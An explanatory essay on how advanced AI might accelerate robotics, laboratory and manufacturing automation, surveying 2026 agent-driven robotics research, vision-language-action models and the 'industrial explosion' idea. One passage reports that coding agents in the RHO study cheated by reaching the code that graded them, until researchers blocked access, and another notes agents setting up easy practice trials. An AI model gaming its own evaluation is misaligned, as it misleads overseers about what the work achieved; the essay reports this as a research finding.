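# How advanced AI could accelerate the automation of robotics, laboratories and manufacturing

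## What would it mean for AI to speed up the automation of physical work?

Automating physical work means having machines take over bodily tasks from people, such as welding a car door, carrying boxes or measuring out a chemical. It began long before modern AI. In 1957 the clinical chemist Leonard Skeggs introduced the AutoAnalyzer, which let one technician run 60 blood tests an hour, and by the 1990s drug companies were screening hundreds of thousands of compounds a day. Most of this machinery repeats a fixed sequence of steps. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026) recounts that laboratory machines broke down when a cap stuck or a tube was in the wrong place, so people kept doing the irregular part of the work.

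AI might take over some of that irregular part, and it might also help engineers build better machines. Discussions of the subject usually focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The most useful definition of AGI is AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost, and Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the term similarly. Other definitions leave out the physical world. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and by that test rates Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, as "almost" AGI. An AI could pass that test without ever moving an object. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that the gap between remote and physical work is smaller than it looks, because doing every remote job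 already takes real-time control, spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects behave, and a system with those skills has what it needs to run a machine.

Today's AI agents fall short of that but do a fair amount of research and engineering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's coding agents (language models that write, run and revise programs on their own to reach a goal) succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

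### AI as researcher, controller and manager

AI can act on physical work by three routes, and they need different things to succeed.

As a researcher, AI invents better robots, instruments and manufacturing processes, but it produces only a design or a program, which somebody still has to build and test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Libnanews' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) identifies them as a USB speaker, a voice-assistant box and a portable virtual pet, and says engineers at a partner company, Diode, assembled them. The circuits worked without electrical changes. But the model had no connection to test instruments or manufacturing machines, and the prototypes had not yet gone through thermal testing or certification.

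As a controller, AI operates the machine, so the same robot arm can do more with a better program and no change in hardware. Binder's evidence comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot at a distance. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used teleoperation to build underwater structures and perform surgery. If a machine can do skilled work with a person at the controls, its body is good enough and what it lacked was a competent operator. This establishes that such work is possible, but the argument is weaker on cost because, as Binder notes, remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. Many roboticists also think the operator is the smaller part of the problem. One told the newsletter ChinaTalk that a finished general-purpose robot brain would bring the field only about 20% of the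 way to any real effect on the world. *Robots Still Suck*, ChinaTalk's report from the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026, repeats the remark.

AI can act as a manager, planning production and instructing and coordinating the people who do the physical work. The research organisation Forethought calls this AI-directed human labour, and its paper *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) sketches how it might work. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones. An AI system would follow what each worker does, give specific advice on the spot, and search the pooled recordings for ways to run the whole factory better. On a large project, it would also adjust the plan as people work faster or slower than expected. This requires no new robots, so the only technical progress it depends on is in AI's cognitive ability. However, people would have to be willing to work under that kind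 of supervision, and the law would have to allow it.

One project can combine these routes. If a company wants a stronger magnet for its motors, AI could propose the alloy, order the materials, tell a technician how to prepare the sample, and then run the furnace. Research is limited by how long experiments take, control by which machines already exist, and management by the number of people and how fast they can physically work.

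### What a robot consists of

A robot repeatedly senses its surroundings, computes a movement and carries it out. It senses with cameras, touch sensors and devices that measure the angles of its joints. Figure 03, a humanoid robot from the American company Figure AI, has extra cameras in its palms for when an object blocks the view from its head. Its fingertips can detect a force as small as three grams, about the weight of a small coin, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*.

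An actuator is a device that moves part of a machine. In most robots, it is an electric motor with gearing. Electric motors naturally spin fast with little turning force, but a robot's elbow has to turn slowly and lift a load. A precision gearbox, called a reducer, lowers the speed and increases the turning force. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a motor spinning at 3,000 revolutions per minute turns the joint at 30 revolutions per minute, with close to 100 times the turning force after friction losses. The gears must fit very closely because a little looseness at the shoulder becomes a large wobble at the hand.

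Hands are harder still, because many small actuators have to fit into a tight space. ChinaTalk found that the best hands from the Chinese maker Sharpa cost $50,000 each, while Binder reports that Unitree, another Chinese company, sells an entire child-sized humanoid for around $13,500. A mobile robot also carries a battery, whose weight and capacity limit how long it can work between charges, whereas an arm fixed to a factory floor can use mains power.

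The remaining part is the policy, the program or trained network that turns sensor readings into movements. Figure's policy, Helix 02, has three layers that run at different speeds. The top layer interprets language and plans the task. The middle layer, a network that connects every sensor to every joint, updates 200 times a second. The bottom layer, a small network, corrects balance and posture 1,000 times a second. This division makes sense because a robot can take a moment to work out which plate to pick up next, but would fall over if it took that long to react to a stumble. The bottom network learned from more than 1,000 hours of human movement data, and Figure says it replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code.

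Engineers can write a policy by hand, as they did for decades, or train one. The leading type of trained policy is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction ("put the red ball in the blue bin") and outputs robot movements. Developers start with a general AI model that already handles images and text, then train it further, mostly on recordings of people teleoperating robots, to produce joint angles and gripper commands. Alternatively, a coding agent can write the control program. Cuarto Poder's *Dan cuerpo a Openclaw* describes an experiment in which agents calibrated the joints of a cheap hobby arm, wrote a script to find and grip a red ball, and then helped train a separate model for the same arm.

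General models have recently begun to control robots without a robot-specific policy in between. Fable 5.2 succeeded in 64.9% of attempts on RoboDojo, a test of controlling two simulated robot arms. That is far above many models built for robotics, according to ChinaTalk. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of a video in which the model controls physical robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap.

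An industrial arm differs from a general-purpose robot more in its policy, the software that chooses its actions, than in its hardware. An engineer programs the arm's every motion in advance, such as moving to a point, closing the gripper, swinging left and letting go. That works for years if each part arrives in the same place at the same angle, and factories spend a good deal on conveyors and clamps to make sure it does. A general-purpose robot would do jobs that nobody had programmed individually, in places that change. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, told Cuarto Poder that conventional engineering is reliable but doesn't generalise, while vision-language-action models generalise but are not yet dependable. He hopes AI-written code can bridge the two approaches.

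General-purpose robots are still mostly a goal rather than a product. Jacobs writes in *A startup taught humanoid robots to retrieve packages* that most humanoids still perform isolated tasks in controlled settings, and that a hidden person often steers the ones in demonstration videos. A film of Figure's robot shows it unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions, which the company says it did without human help. Figure did not disclose an error rate or how many attempts the film took.

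### Doubling times and learning curves

Arguments about speed in this field rest partly on doubling times. A doubling time is how long something, such as the number of robots or an economy's total output, takes to double. According to Forethought, the number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years, or about 12% growth a year. At that pace, there would be 32 times as many robots after thirty years. But that pace reflects how many robots companies wanted to buy, given what those robots could do, so it doesn't show how fast robots could multiply if robots built them.

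A learning curve is the regular fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Manufacturers find cheaper methods as they produce more, and the savings track the number of units made more closely than the time elapsed. Forethought lists estimates that hardware industries need between 1 and 2.5 doublings to halve the cost. If it takes two doublings, a part that costs $100 when the factory has made 1,000 of them costs about $71 at 2,000 and $50 at 4,000. Savings come quickly at first but later require enormous volumes, because each doubling takes as many units as all previous production combined.

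Cost and doubling time affect each other. When robots are cheaper, the same effort produces more of them, which shortens the doubling time. Producing more robots then moves the maker further down the learning curve, which lowers the cost again.

### How machines could build more machines and more AI

In the basic loop, AI improves machines, and the machines make more machines, computer chips, and the power stations to run the chips. More chips and power support more AI, which keeps improving the machines.

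Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the loop for chips. Robots would mine and transport the raw materials, then build and operate the chip factories. The chips would be used to train better AI systems, which would design better robots. These steps take very different amounts of time. Training a leading AI model takes about three months by Forethought's estimate, while getting a new chip design into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years.

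An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability, driven by AI improving AI. It could in principle happen through software alone, without robots, and software is the part of the loop that researchers have measured to some extent. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports their conclusion that AI development there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

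An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production, driven by automated industry building more automated industry. Forethought describes an array of factories, each producing parts for machines that produce parts for other machines. The array can reproduce itself as a whole, although no single factory or robot in it can.

The supply of labour limits growth. In Binder's account, a country today gains little by doubling its factories, because it lacks the workers to staff the new ones and cannot manufacture more workers. If machines could do every job in the production chain, this limit would disappear, and output could be used to build more capacity. But if even one component, such as a gearbox, still needed people to finish it, production would still depend on human labour.

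A loop in which robots build more robots does not necessarily speed up. If the technology stays the same, twice as many robots build twice as many new robots in the same time, so the doubling time stays constant. It gets shorter only if the robots also become easier to make.

### From von Neumann to the "industrial explosion"

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work out rigorously how a machine could build its own successor, though the idea is older. By 1948, according to the history *From Idea to Reality*, he had a design with three units and an instruction tape. A building unit reads the tape and constructs whatever machine it describes, a copying unit duplicates the tape, and a control unit coordinates the two. If the tape describes the machine itself, the machine builds a second one, complete with its own copy of the tape.

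The building unit follows the tape as instructions, while the copying unit duplicates it without interpreting it. Using the tape in both ways avoids a regress in which a machine carrying a full description of itself would seem to need a description of that description, and so on endlessly. Von Neumann's purpose went beyond reproduction, since he wanted machines that could also do other useful work and whose offspring could handle harder tasks than their parents.

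Von Neumann's first version was a design for a physical self-replicating machine. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes an automaton that picks girders out of a "sea" of floating parts, fuses them together, and stores information by attaching a girder to its tape or cutting one off. The design left out energy and fuel, and von Neumann never finished it. His second version, on a grid of squares that switch between a small number of states, was easier to treat mathematically but needed around 200,000 squares for one machine and its tape. No computer of the time could run it, and the first working implementation, a simplified one, came in 1995. Neither version could repair itself.

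In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good applied similar reasoning to intelligence. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The argument covers only the design of the better machine, not who would build it or what it would be made of.

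For decades, discussion mostly followed Good in focusing on cognitive ability. In May 2025, Forethought named the physical counterpart an "industrial explosion" in a rough research note published to invite criticism. In 2026, Binder adopted the term and connected it to another part of von Neumann's work, a method for computing the fastest rate at which an economy can grow when it reinvests everything it produces.

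## Can AI agents do robotics research themselves?

AI agents can do robotics research themselves to a limited extent. During 2026, several research groups gave coding agents control of real robots and let them run their own experiments. The agents produced working programs for tasks such as fitting a pin into a hole or stacking blocks, and people had little to do while the experiments ran. Beforehand, though, people chose the task, built the robot station and helped define what counted as success. The agents improved only the robots' policies, not the robots themselves.

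Whether AI agents can do robotics research affects how fast AI could improve machines, because teaching a robot a skill takes a lot of human labour. Somebody has to collect data, put the objects back after each attempt, judge whether the attempt worked and adjust the training code. If agents can do those jobs, a shortage of robotics researchers will hold back progress less than it does now.

### Starting in simulation

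Language models were first used in this kind of research to write rewards, the scores that guide reinforcement learning. The robot's control program, called a policy, tries actions and shifts towards those that score well. An engineer training a robot to walk might award points for matching the requested speed and deduct points for falling. Penalties that are too harsh can stop the robot from learning to walk at all.

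Eureka, a system from 2024, had a language model write a reward as a program, trained a policy on it in a simulator, and had the model revise the reward using statistics from the training run. Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) report in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* that Eureka's rewards matched or beat those of human designers on walking and dexterous handling. DrEureka, from the same year, had a language model choose how widely to vary the simulator's physical settings during training, so that the policy would not depend on their exact values. The aim was to narrow the simulation-to-reality gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot.

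Both systems depended on trials that were quick and easy to run. Eureka's simulator ran thousands of attempts a minute. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENPIRE* that DrEureka put a policy on a real robot only after the revising had stopped.

Later agents took over more of the training process. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) covers HARBOR, in which agents write the reward, the simulated environment and the training scripts. HARBOR's developers tried the resulting policies on four real tasks, ten times each. Success depended heavily on the simulator. Policies from MJLab succeeded in zero to two of ten attempts, while policies from three other simulators succeeded in four to nine. The survey also covers RoboCoach, whose agent rewrites the training code. In one run, it enlarged the neural network, varied the training images and repaired faulty validation code.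 RoboCoach's policies succeeded in 68% of real attempts on average, against 51% for reference policies with the same budget.

In their own study from March 2026, Khandelwal and Gupta set Anthropic's model Claude the task of making a simulated four-legged robot walk over rough ground. A person gave short instructions, such as to consult published training recipes, and Claude ran more than 70 experiments in fourteen waves on a workstation with four graphics processors. It read the logs, guessed what was wrong, changed the code, started new runs and stopped the ones that had hung.

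The hanging runs were the main early problem. The agent changed the number of simulated robots, the starting positions and the simulator's memory settings, but the runs still froze. It then varied the terrain and traced most of the freezes to boxes and stair-like shapes. On smoother ground, runs lasted long enough to compare. Next, the agent copied four reward terms from a published recipe but weighted them so heavily that the robots fell over immediately. It then lowered the weights.

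The best policy kept the robot upright to the end of 97% of runs, with a speed error of 0.263. Khandelwal and Gupta also report a roughly sixteenfold rise in the reward, but the agent had rewritten the reward function, so the speed error is a better measure of progress. That error had already reached 0.29 in the eighth wave, so the last six waves reduced it only a little. The agent's work seems closer to that of a diligent junior engineer whose supervisor picks the topic than to I. J. Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines.

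Agents can also skip the neural network and write the whole control program. In *RHO*, Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent revise a population of such programs after watching them fail in simulation, and kept any program that was best at something. On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that rearranges familiar household tasks, the final program succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 12.8% for a leading vision-language-action model. In the first versions of the experiment, the coding agents cheated, and the researchers had to block their access to the code that graded them.

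### Getting a real robot to respond

An agent that moves from simulation to real hardware first has to make an unfamiliar machine work. Anthropic tested this in August 2025 with eight employees, none of them experienced in robotics. It randomly split them into two teams of four and asked each team to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude.

The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six, according to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). On tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Most of its advantage came from connecting a laptop to the robot dog's camera and lidar, a sensor that maps the surroundings with laser light. The other team believed wrong information online, dismissed the easiest connection method, and still had no working link by lunchtime, so the organisers eventually gave them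 a hint.

Neither dog learned to fetch on its own. The one with the program Claude wrote could find the ball, walk up to it and push it around, but couldn't bring it back. For a while it also had trouble seeing the ball, because the team had trained it to recognise green balls and the ball was on green artificial grass.

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the exercise with no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, typed the opening instruction, approved commands and told the model when to start the next task. Claude Opus 4.7 did the rest. It took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. Ten months earlier, the best Claude model, working without a human team, had failed at the first step, connecting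 to the dog.

Opus 4.7 could steer the robot dog behind the ball and knock it roughly towards home, but still had too little control to bring it back. People using the manufacturer's controller had brought it back after some practice, by watching the ball drift and correcting the next push. An Anthropic researcher who knew more about robotics also wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously.

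The speed difference is striking, but it comes from a single one-day trial in which a company compared its own model with its own staff, who were novices in robotics. An experienced roboticist would presumably have connected to the robot dog much sooner than they did. The trial also didn't require anyone to work out how the dog should move its legs. Still, the result shows that an agent can now connect hardware to software in minutes, a chore that took four capable programmers most of a morning.

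### How physical autoresearch works

Nudging a ball accurately takes repeated attempts and corrections, so an agent needs a way to practise. In physical autoresearch, AI agents propose, run and judge experiments on real robots with little human help. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder than letting agents improve software. Software tests cost little, many can run at once, and a programmer can usually restore the earlier version if a change fails. Robot trials take real time and wear out the gripper, and the objects have to be put back afterwards. The sensors used to judge the outcome can also be wrong, and restoring the old program does not repair a broken part.

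Xiao and colleagues at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley built ENPIRE to deal with these problems. One of its tasks is to push a pin into a 4-millimetre hole.

Before training, the agents build a test environment while a person checks their work. They limit where the arm may move, and crossing a limit counts as a failure. They also write a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. A person records a few minutes of good and bad attempts and specifies how accurate and fast the check must be, and the agent tries methods until its program can distinguish the good attempts from the bad. For the pin, it used a combination of the camera image, the gripper's height and the force on the gripper. For fastening a zip tie, it used two cameras, because from a single angle a strap can appear to have gone through the head when it hasn't.

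The agents then write a reset routine that lets the robot set up its next attempt itself. In the pin task, the reset has the robot pick up a pin and hold it over the hole, so each trial starts at the hardest step. The gripper can press only up to a set force, so a misaligned pin stalls the arm without breaking anything, which matters when the robot runs unattended. Once the environment is ready, the agents can use it but not change it, which seems a sensible precaution after the cheating in RHO.

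Each agent then gets the training code and a goal, such as succeeding in 50 consecutive attempts. It reads the literature, forms a hypothesis, edits the code, runs the robot, and studies the logs and videos before editing again. It may train a network to imitate recorded examples, use reinforcement learning, code rules directly, or combine these methods. Eight identical stations can work at once, each with two robot arms, cameras, one graphics processor and its own agent. The agents share code through Git, a version-control system, and copy what worked for other agents.

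In one run on the pin task, the agents went through more than 70 ideas, and a few accounted for most of the progress. One of these, keeping the reinforcement-learning policy close to recorded demonstrations, raised the team's average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Later refinements, such as changing how many examples the network trained on at a time, added about one point each.

Besides pin insertion, the tasks were Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block into a target outline), seating a graphics card in its socket, and cutting the tail off a zip tie with scissors. Xiao and colleagues report 99% success on Push-T, pin insertion and zip-tie cutting. They count an attempt as successful if the robot completes the task within eight tries, and the robot sees each failure before trying again. This measure is fair for jobs in which a failed try wastes only a few seconds, but it is lenient. If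 the tries were independent, a policy with a 44% chance of success on each try would reach 99% within eight. The single-try success rate would be more useful to a factory that needs the part to go in first time.

The experiment also illustrates the simulation-to-reality gap. Xiao and colleagues gave Push-T to three coding agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. All three solved it in simulation. The GPT and Opus agents reached 95% in about two hours, and the Kimi agent took about twice as long. On the real table, two of the three failed. Friction and the motion of the block varied from trial to trial and from robot to robot, so a rule that had worked once might not work the next time. These models date from the spring of 2026 and newer ones are stronger, but writing better code does not remove the variation in friction.

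### What eight robots buy

Xiao and colleagues found that research went faster with more robots and agents. One agent with one robot took about five hours to solve Push-T, while eight agents with eight robots took about two. The same increase cut the time for pin insertion from over 90 minutes to about 40.

Eight times the equipment gave 2.5 times the speed on Push-T and at least 2.25 times on the pins. The larger fleet also used more robot time, solving Push-T in 16 robot-hours compared with 5 for a single robot. On average, each doubling of the fleet cut the time for Push-T by about a quarter. At that rate, making the work ten times faster would take nearly 190 robots. Two measurements are weak evidence for such a projection, and the trend could easily get worse, but they are reason to doubt that a thousand robots would do a thousand times the research.

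Much of the loss comes from coordination. As the fleet grew, the agents spent more time reading and summarising one another's work and less time running the robots. Their use of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then jumped at eight. The tokens needed for a successful policy rose far faster than the waiting time fell. Sharing results more efficiently would probably fix some of this. Some would remain, because eight agents that start from the same code will often test similar ideas, and the best idea may depend on the result of an earlier one.

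These times also leave out the construction of the environment. *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) started timing at an earlier stage. Its agents received cameras, two arms and basic commands, and had to calibrate the robot and write its controllers themselves. The time to a first success ranged from 1.5 hours for collecting blocks in a bowl to 45 hours for a version of Push-T. The two projects used different robots and standards of success, so their times aren't directly comparable, but preparation probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

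The same group also lost time when, for a while, it had a separate agent review every program before the robot ran it. The typical pause between trials was 16.9 minutes with the reviewer and 3.4 minutes without. In 45 hours of reviewed work on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the robot never got a disk onto a peg. After the group dropped the reviewer, the robot did so within 2.8 hours of its first test of the grasp. The later phase could build on the earlier one, so the reviewer may not explain the whole delay. Still, when an agent can test a program on the robot, another attempt may be more useful than a long discussion beforehand.

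### Learning, or just trying again?

An agent's success rate can rise because it has learned, but also because it made more attempts, had a lucky run, or read information from the simulator that no real robot would have. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these explanations in *SEAR*. Their study, published in October by a team at Luma AI, covers seven language models, 330 simulated and five physical tasks, and more than four years of combined agent running time.

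The researchers compared one long session with the best of three fresh, shorter sessions that took the same total time. They also ran agents with and without a library of skills and notes from earlier tasks. A separate program, which the agents could not edit, graded the final policies on starting positions the agents had never seen. The researchers repeated most of the simulated experiments three times because two identical runs could produce results 20 percentage points apart.

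Part of the improvement came simply from making more attempts. When a model usually got its first success quickly, three short sessions did about as well as one long one. Long sessions helped when a short one would have ended before anything worked. On RoboLab, the hardest group of simulated tasks, Kimi K3 scored 30.1% after a two-hour session, compared with 6.4% for the best of three 40-minute attempts.

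Inherited skills helped most where a model already succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time, raising its success rate by an average of 12 percentage points. The gain was 0.9 points where the model succeeded more than 80% of the time, and 3 points where it succeeded less than 30% of the time, since a model that rarely succeeds produces few skills worth saving. In one task, Kimi K3 failed all ten test attempts to pick up a banana because it set the gripper's angle from the banana's listed position. It succeeded in all ten when it used a skill from an earlier task to find the banana's long axis and pinch across it.

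The contents of the library mattered as much as having one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% on RoboLab with no library, 42.4% with its own, and 60.6% with one written by Claude Opus 5. Mistakes also carried over to later attempts. In one run, Opus 5 wrote a faulty success check and saved it as fact. The check then approved 699 attempts, 91% of them wrongly. That run ended at 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

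What the agents learned also worked less well the more the situation differed from the original task. Opus 5's programs succeeded 87.8% of the time on new starting positions of a practised task, 59.7% when the scene or the hardware changed, 33.3% on new tasks in the same simulator, and 28.7% on new tasks in a different simulator. General routines for gripping and moving transferred fairly well, but complete solutions to particular tasks did not.

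On real robots, the agents practised each task for up to 12 hours. An operator then set up new scenes. With their programs frozen, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70.2%, GPT-6 Astra 41.4% and Opus 5 35.6%. The researchers then let two of the models act live, looking at the scene and choosing commands as the task went on. GPT-6 Astra's score rose to 88.0%. In at least 9 of its 25 live episodes, it detected a mistake in a fresh image and corrected it, which its frozen program could not do. Fable 5.1 wrote scripts for nearly everything even when live, and scored 66.4%, about the same as before.

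Those numbers come from one practice run per model and five live scenes per task, so the size of the jump could change considerably if the experiment were repeated. Acting live also took longer, with a typical episode using 12.8 minutes of robot time compared with 3.8 for a frozen program. PyRUA-REAL reports a similar tradeoff between speed and success. Its frozen program for stacking five blocks finished a cycle in about 3 minutes, while an agent writing code during the task took 13.7. When the task was plugging in an Ethernet cable, however, the scripted version failed all four attempts, and a version with an agent making decisions between movements succeeded in 10 of 17.

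The robots did worse on the operator's scenes than their practice results had suggested. Six of the frozen-program practice runs ended early because the robot had succeeded ten times in a row. Only one of those six policies then succeeded on all of the operator's ten scenes, and two succeeded on only four each. The agents had set up their own practice attempts, and few of these had hard starting positions. In Push-T, only 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice attempts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 scenes. The agent's reset program tended to leave the block near the target angle, although nobody had told the agent to make practice easy.

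This difficulty applies to physical autoresearch in general, because robots need an automatic reset to run unattended. ENPIRE starts each trial at the hardest step and can vary the objects' positions during the reset, which should help. It would help more if an independent person, or at least an independent program, chose the test scenes.

### What people still do

In all of these experiments, people chose the tasks, bought and assembled the robots, and wrote or supplied the basic software for seeing and moving. In ENPIRE, people also recorded the examples of success and failure and checked the environment. In SEAR, an operator laid out the test scenes and confirmed the scores. Most of this work is needed only once, so a team teaching a robot hundreds of similar skills might do little of it for each skill.

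Agents also repeatedly need help from people when their approach fails. In PyRUA-REAL, they could carry out and refine an idea far more reliably than they could tell that they needed a different one, and they sometimes kept refining a method that could not work. On one simulated task, success improved only after a person suggested a vision model that the agent had overlooked. Another time, a person had to explain that the robot was detecting contact where there was none.

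*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes the clearest failure. Wang ran an agent system through 123 rounds of improvement over several weeks. In simulation, a robot had to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The agents could write new skills and install outside models, while people could repair only the testing software. The agents made progress early on, when they worked out that the jars were out of view and built a skill for looking around. But the robot never completed the task. Its vision software could find shelves but couldn't identify the top one, and the agents tried to compensate with geometric rules until one skill reached about three thousand lines. Wang also had to repair the testing software about twice for every change that passed its tests.

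Wang concludes that the agent was rarely the bottleneck, and that a stronger agent would have written the same kind of useless rules faster. I would be cautious about using this to predict what next year's agents can do, because it comes from one uncontrolled experiment with one main task.

The agents eventually installed models that could interpret "top shelf", but the robot's program never called them. This seems more like a flaw in this system's design than a permanent limit.

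Good's intelligence explosion requires the research process to improve, not only the robots. Luo and colleagues reviewed the physical studies for evidence of this and found robots and training procedures that improved, but no experiment that isolated a gain from a system improving its own ability to make improvements. SEAR's libraries come closest, since an agent with good notes from earlier tasks does better on later ones, but the underlying language model stays the same.

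All of this work measures how well agents teach set skills to existing robots. The evidence that agents can invent better robots is weaker. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven combinations of models and coding tools on 51 simulated engineering tasks, including the design of a wheeled base that could carry several kinds of arm. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led clearly overall. In mechanical design, the gaps between models were much smaller, and no model made consistently sound decisions, especially when a choice had delayed or indirect physical consequences.

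These experiments also don't measure how much AI agents would speed up robotics as a whole. Project Fetch timed AI against people, but the people were beginners. Measuring the overall speedup would require giving agents to half of a group of experienced robotics teams and counting how many reliable new skills each half produced over several months.

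## What keeps robots from doing most manual work today?

Robots can't yet do most manual work because they make too many mistakes when a job differs from what they practised, and because their hands are clumsy and have little sense of touch. Safety rules, speed and batteries also matter, though the last two mostly affect how much a robot is worth. The best robots of 2026 can fold laundry or pack phones, often with success rates above 90%. Success rates fall in most manual jobs because they involve many such steps and small surprises.

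### How a vision-language-action model learns to move

Hopes for general-purpose robots rest mainly on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Physical Intelligence, which makes these models for many kinds of robot, built one.

The developers started with Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It had already learned from images and text, without a robot, so it could connect a picture of a fridge with the words "open the fridge door", but it could not move a robot arm.

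Next, a person teleoperates a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, joint angles and motor commands. Each moment becomes a training example, in which the network predicts the person's next movements from the images and the task instruction. Training adjusts the network until its predictions come close to what the person did.

Often more than one movement would work. If a cup blocks the arm's path, the arm can go around it on the left or the right, but the average of those two paths runs into the cup. To avoid averaging, π0.7 has a second, smaller network that starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into a single movement. It produces 50 commands at a time, which is one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and by then the model has processed new images and prepared the next batch.

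A robot that only imitates people also copies their hesitations, and it sees few examples of how to recover from its own errors. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning. Physical Intelligence did this on real robots, rather than in a simulator, for π*0.6, a model it introduced in November 2025. The company said the model could double the number of tasks a robot finishes in a given time, according to The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (2025).

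Reinforcement learning had produced specialist models, each good at one kind of task. Ai and colleagues added recordings of these specialists to the training data for π0.7 so that a single general model could learn from all of them. They also included failed attempts, which a robot would normally learn to imitate. To prevent this, they labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot performs a task, it gets a prompt specifying a fast run with a quality score of 5 and no mistakes.

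They tested the labels on folding T-shirts and shorts, training separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings, and on all of them. Adding the poorer recordings could make the robot worse without labels, but the robot kept improving when labels were included. This is useful because good recordings are scarce.

### What the best models can do

Without further training for each task, π0.7 made espresso, built boxes and folded laundry about as well as the specialist models. Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data. The rates drop to 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, the model followed sequences of three to six instructions much more reliably than its predecessors.

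The robot still needed a person's help with long, unfamiliar tasks. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, but it could when a person gave it one step at a time, such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used those instructions to train a planner, which did roughly as well without the person. They caution that they cannot be sure which tasks are really new to the model because their collection of recordings is so large.

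The most direct comparison with people involved folding a shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms. The model had learned to fold laundry only on smaller, lighter arms. Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots, had never folded a shirt with the industrial arms either. They succeeded on 80.6% of their first attempts, and the model succeeded 80% of the time. The model also changed its grip, taking hold of the cloth from straight above, whereas people using the smaller arms had often tilted the gripper. At this task, the model was about as good as an expert operator new to the machine, though a person folding the shirt by hand would hardly ever fail.

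Reliability can be higher on a narrower job. Generalist's April 2026 announcement, *GEN-1*, reports 99% success at folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners, after about an hour of robot recordings for each task. The company's previous model averaged 64% on those tasks, and a network without the general training averaged 19%. GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds, versus about 34 for earlier models, and it can work faster than the demonstrations it learned from. Generalist says that some other tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and that some jobs would need a higher rate.

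The developers measured all these results themselves, on tasks they had chosen. A working business is a harder test. At Sea Breeze Cleaners, a laundry robot with a Physical Intelligence model ran by itself 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). If a person has to step in for the remaining 8%, each robot needs nearly five minutes of help an hour, so one person could look after at most twelve robots, and only if no two needed help at once.

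### Too little data

Language models learned from trillions of words already on the internet. Robots have no comparable data on how people handle objects, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. People have to record it, and doing so by teleoperation is slow because the operator usually feels no forces, has a poor view and has to wait for the robot to respond.

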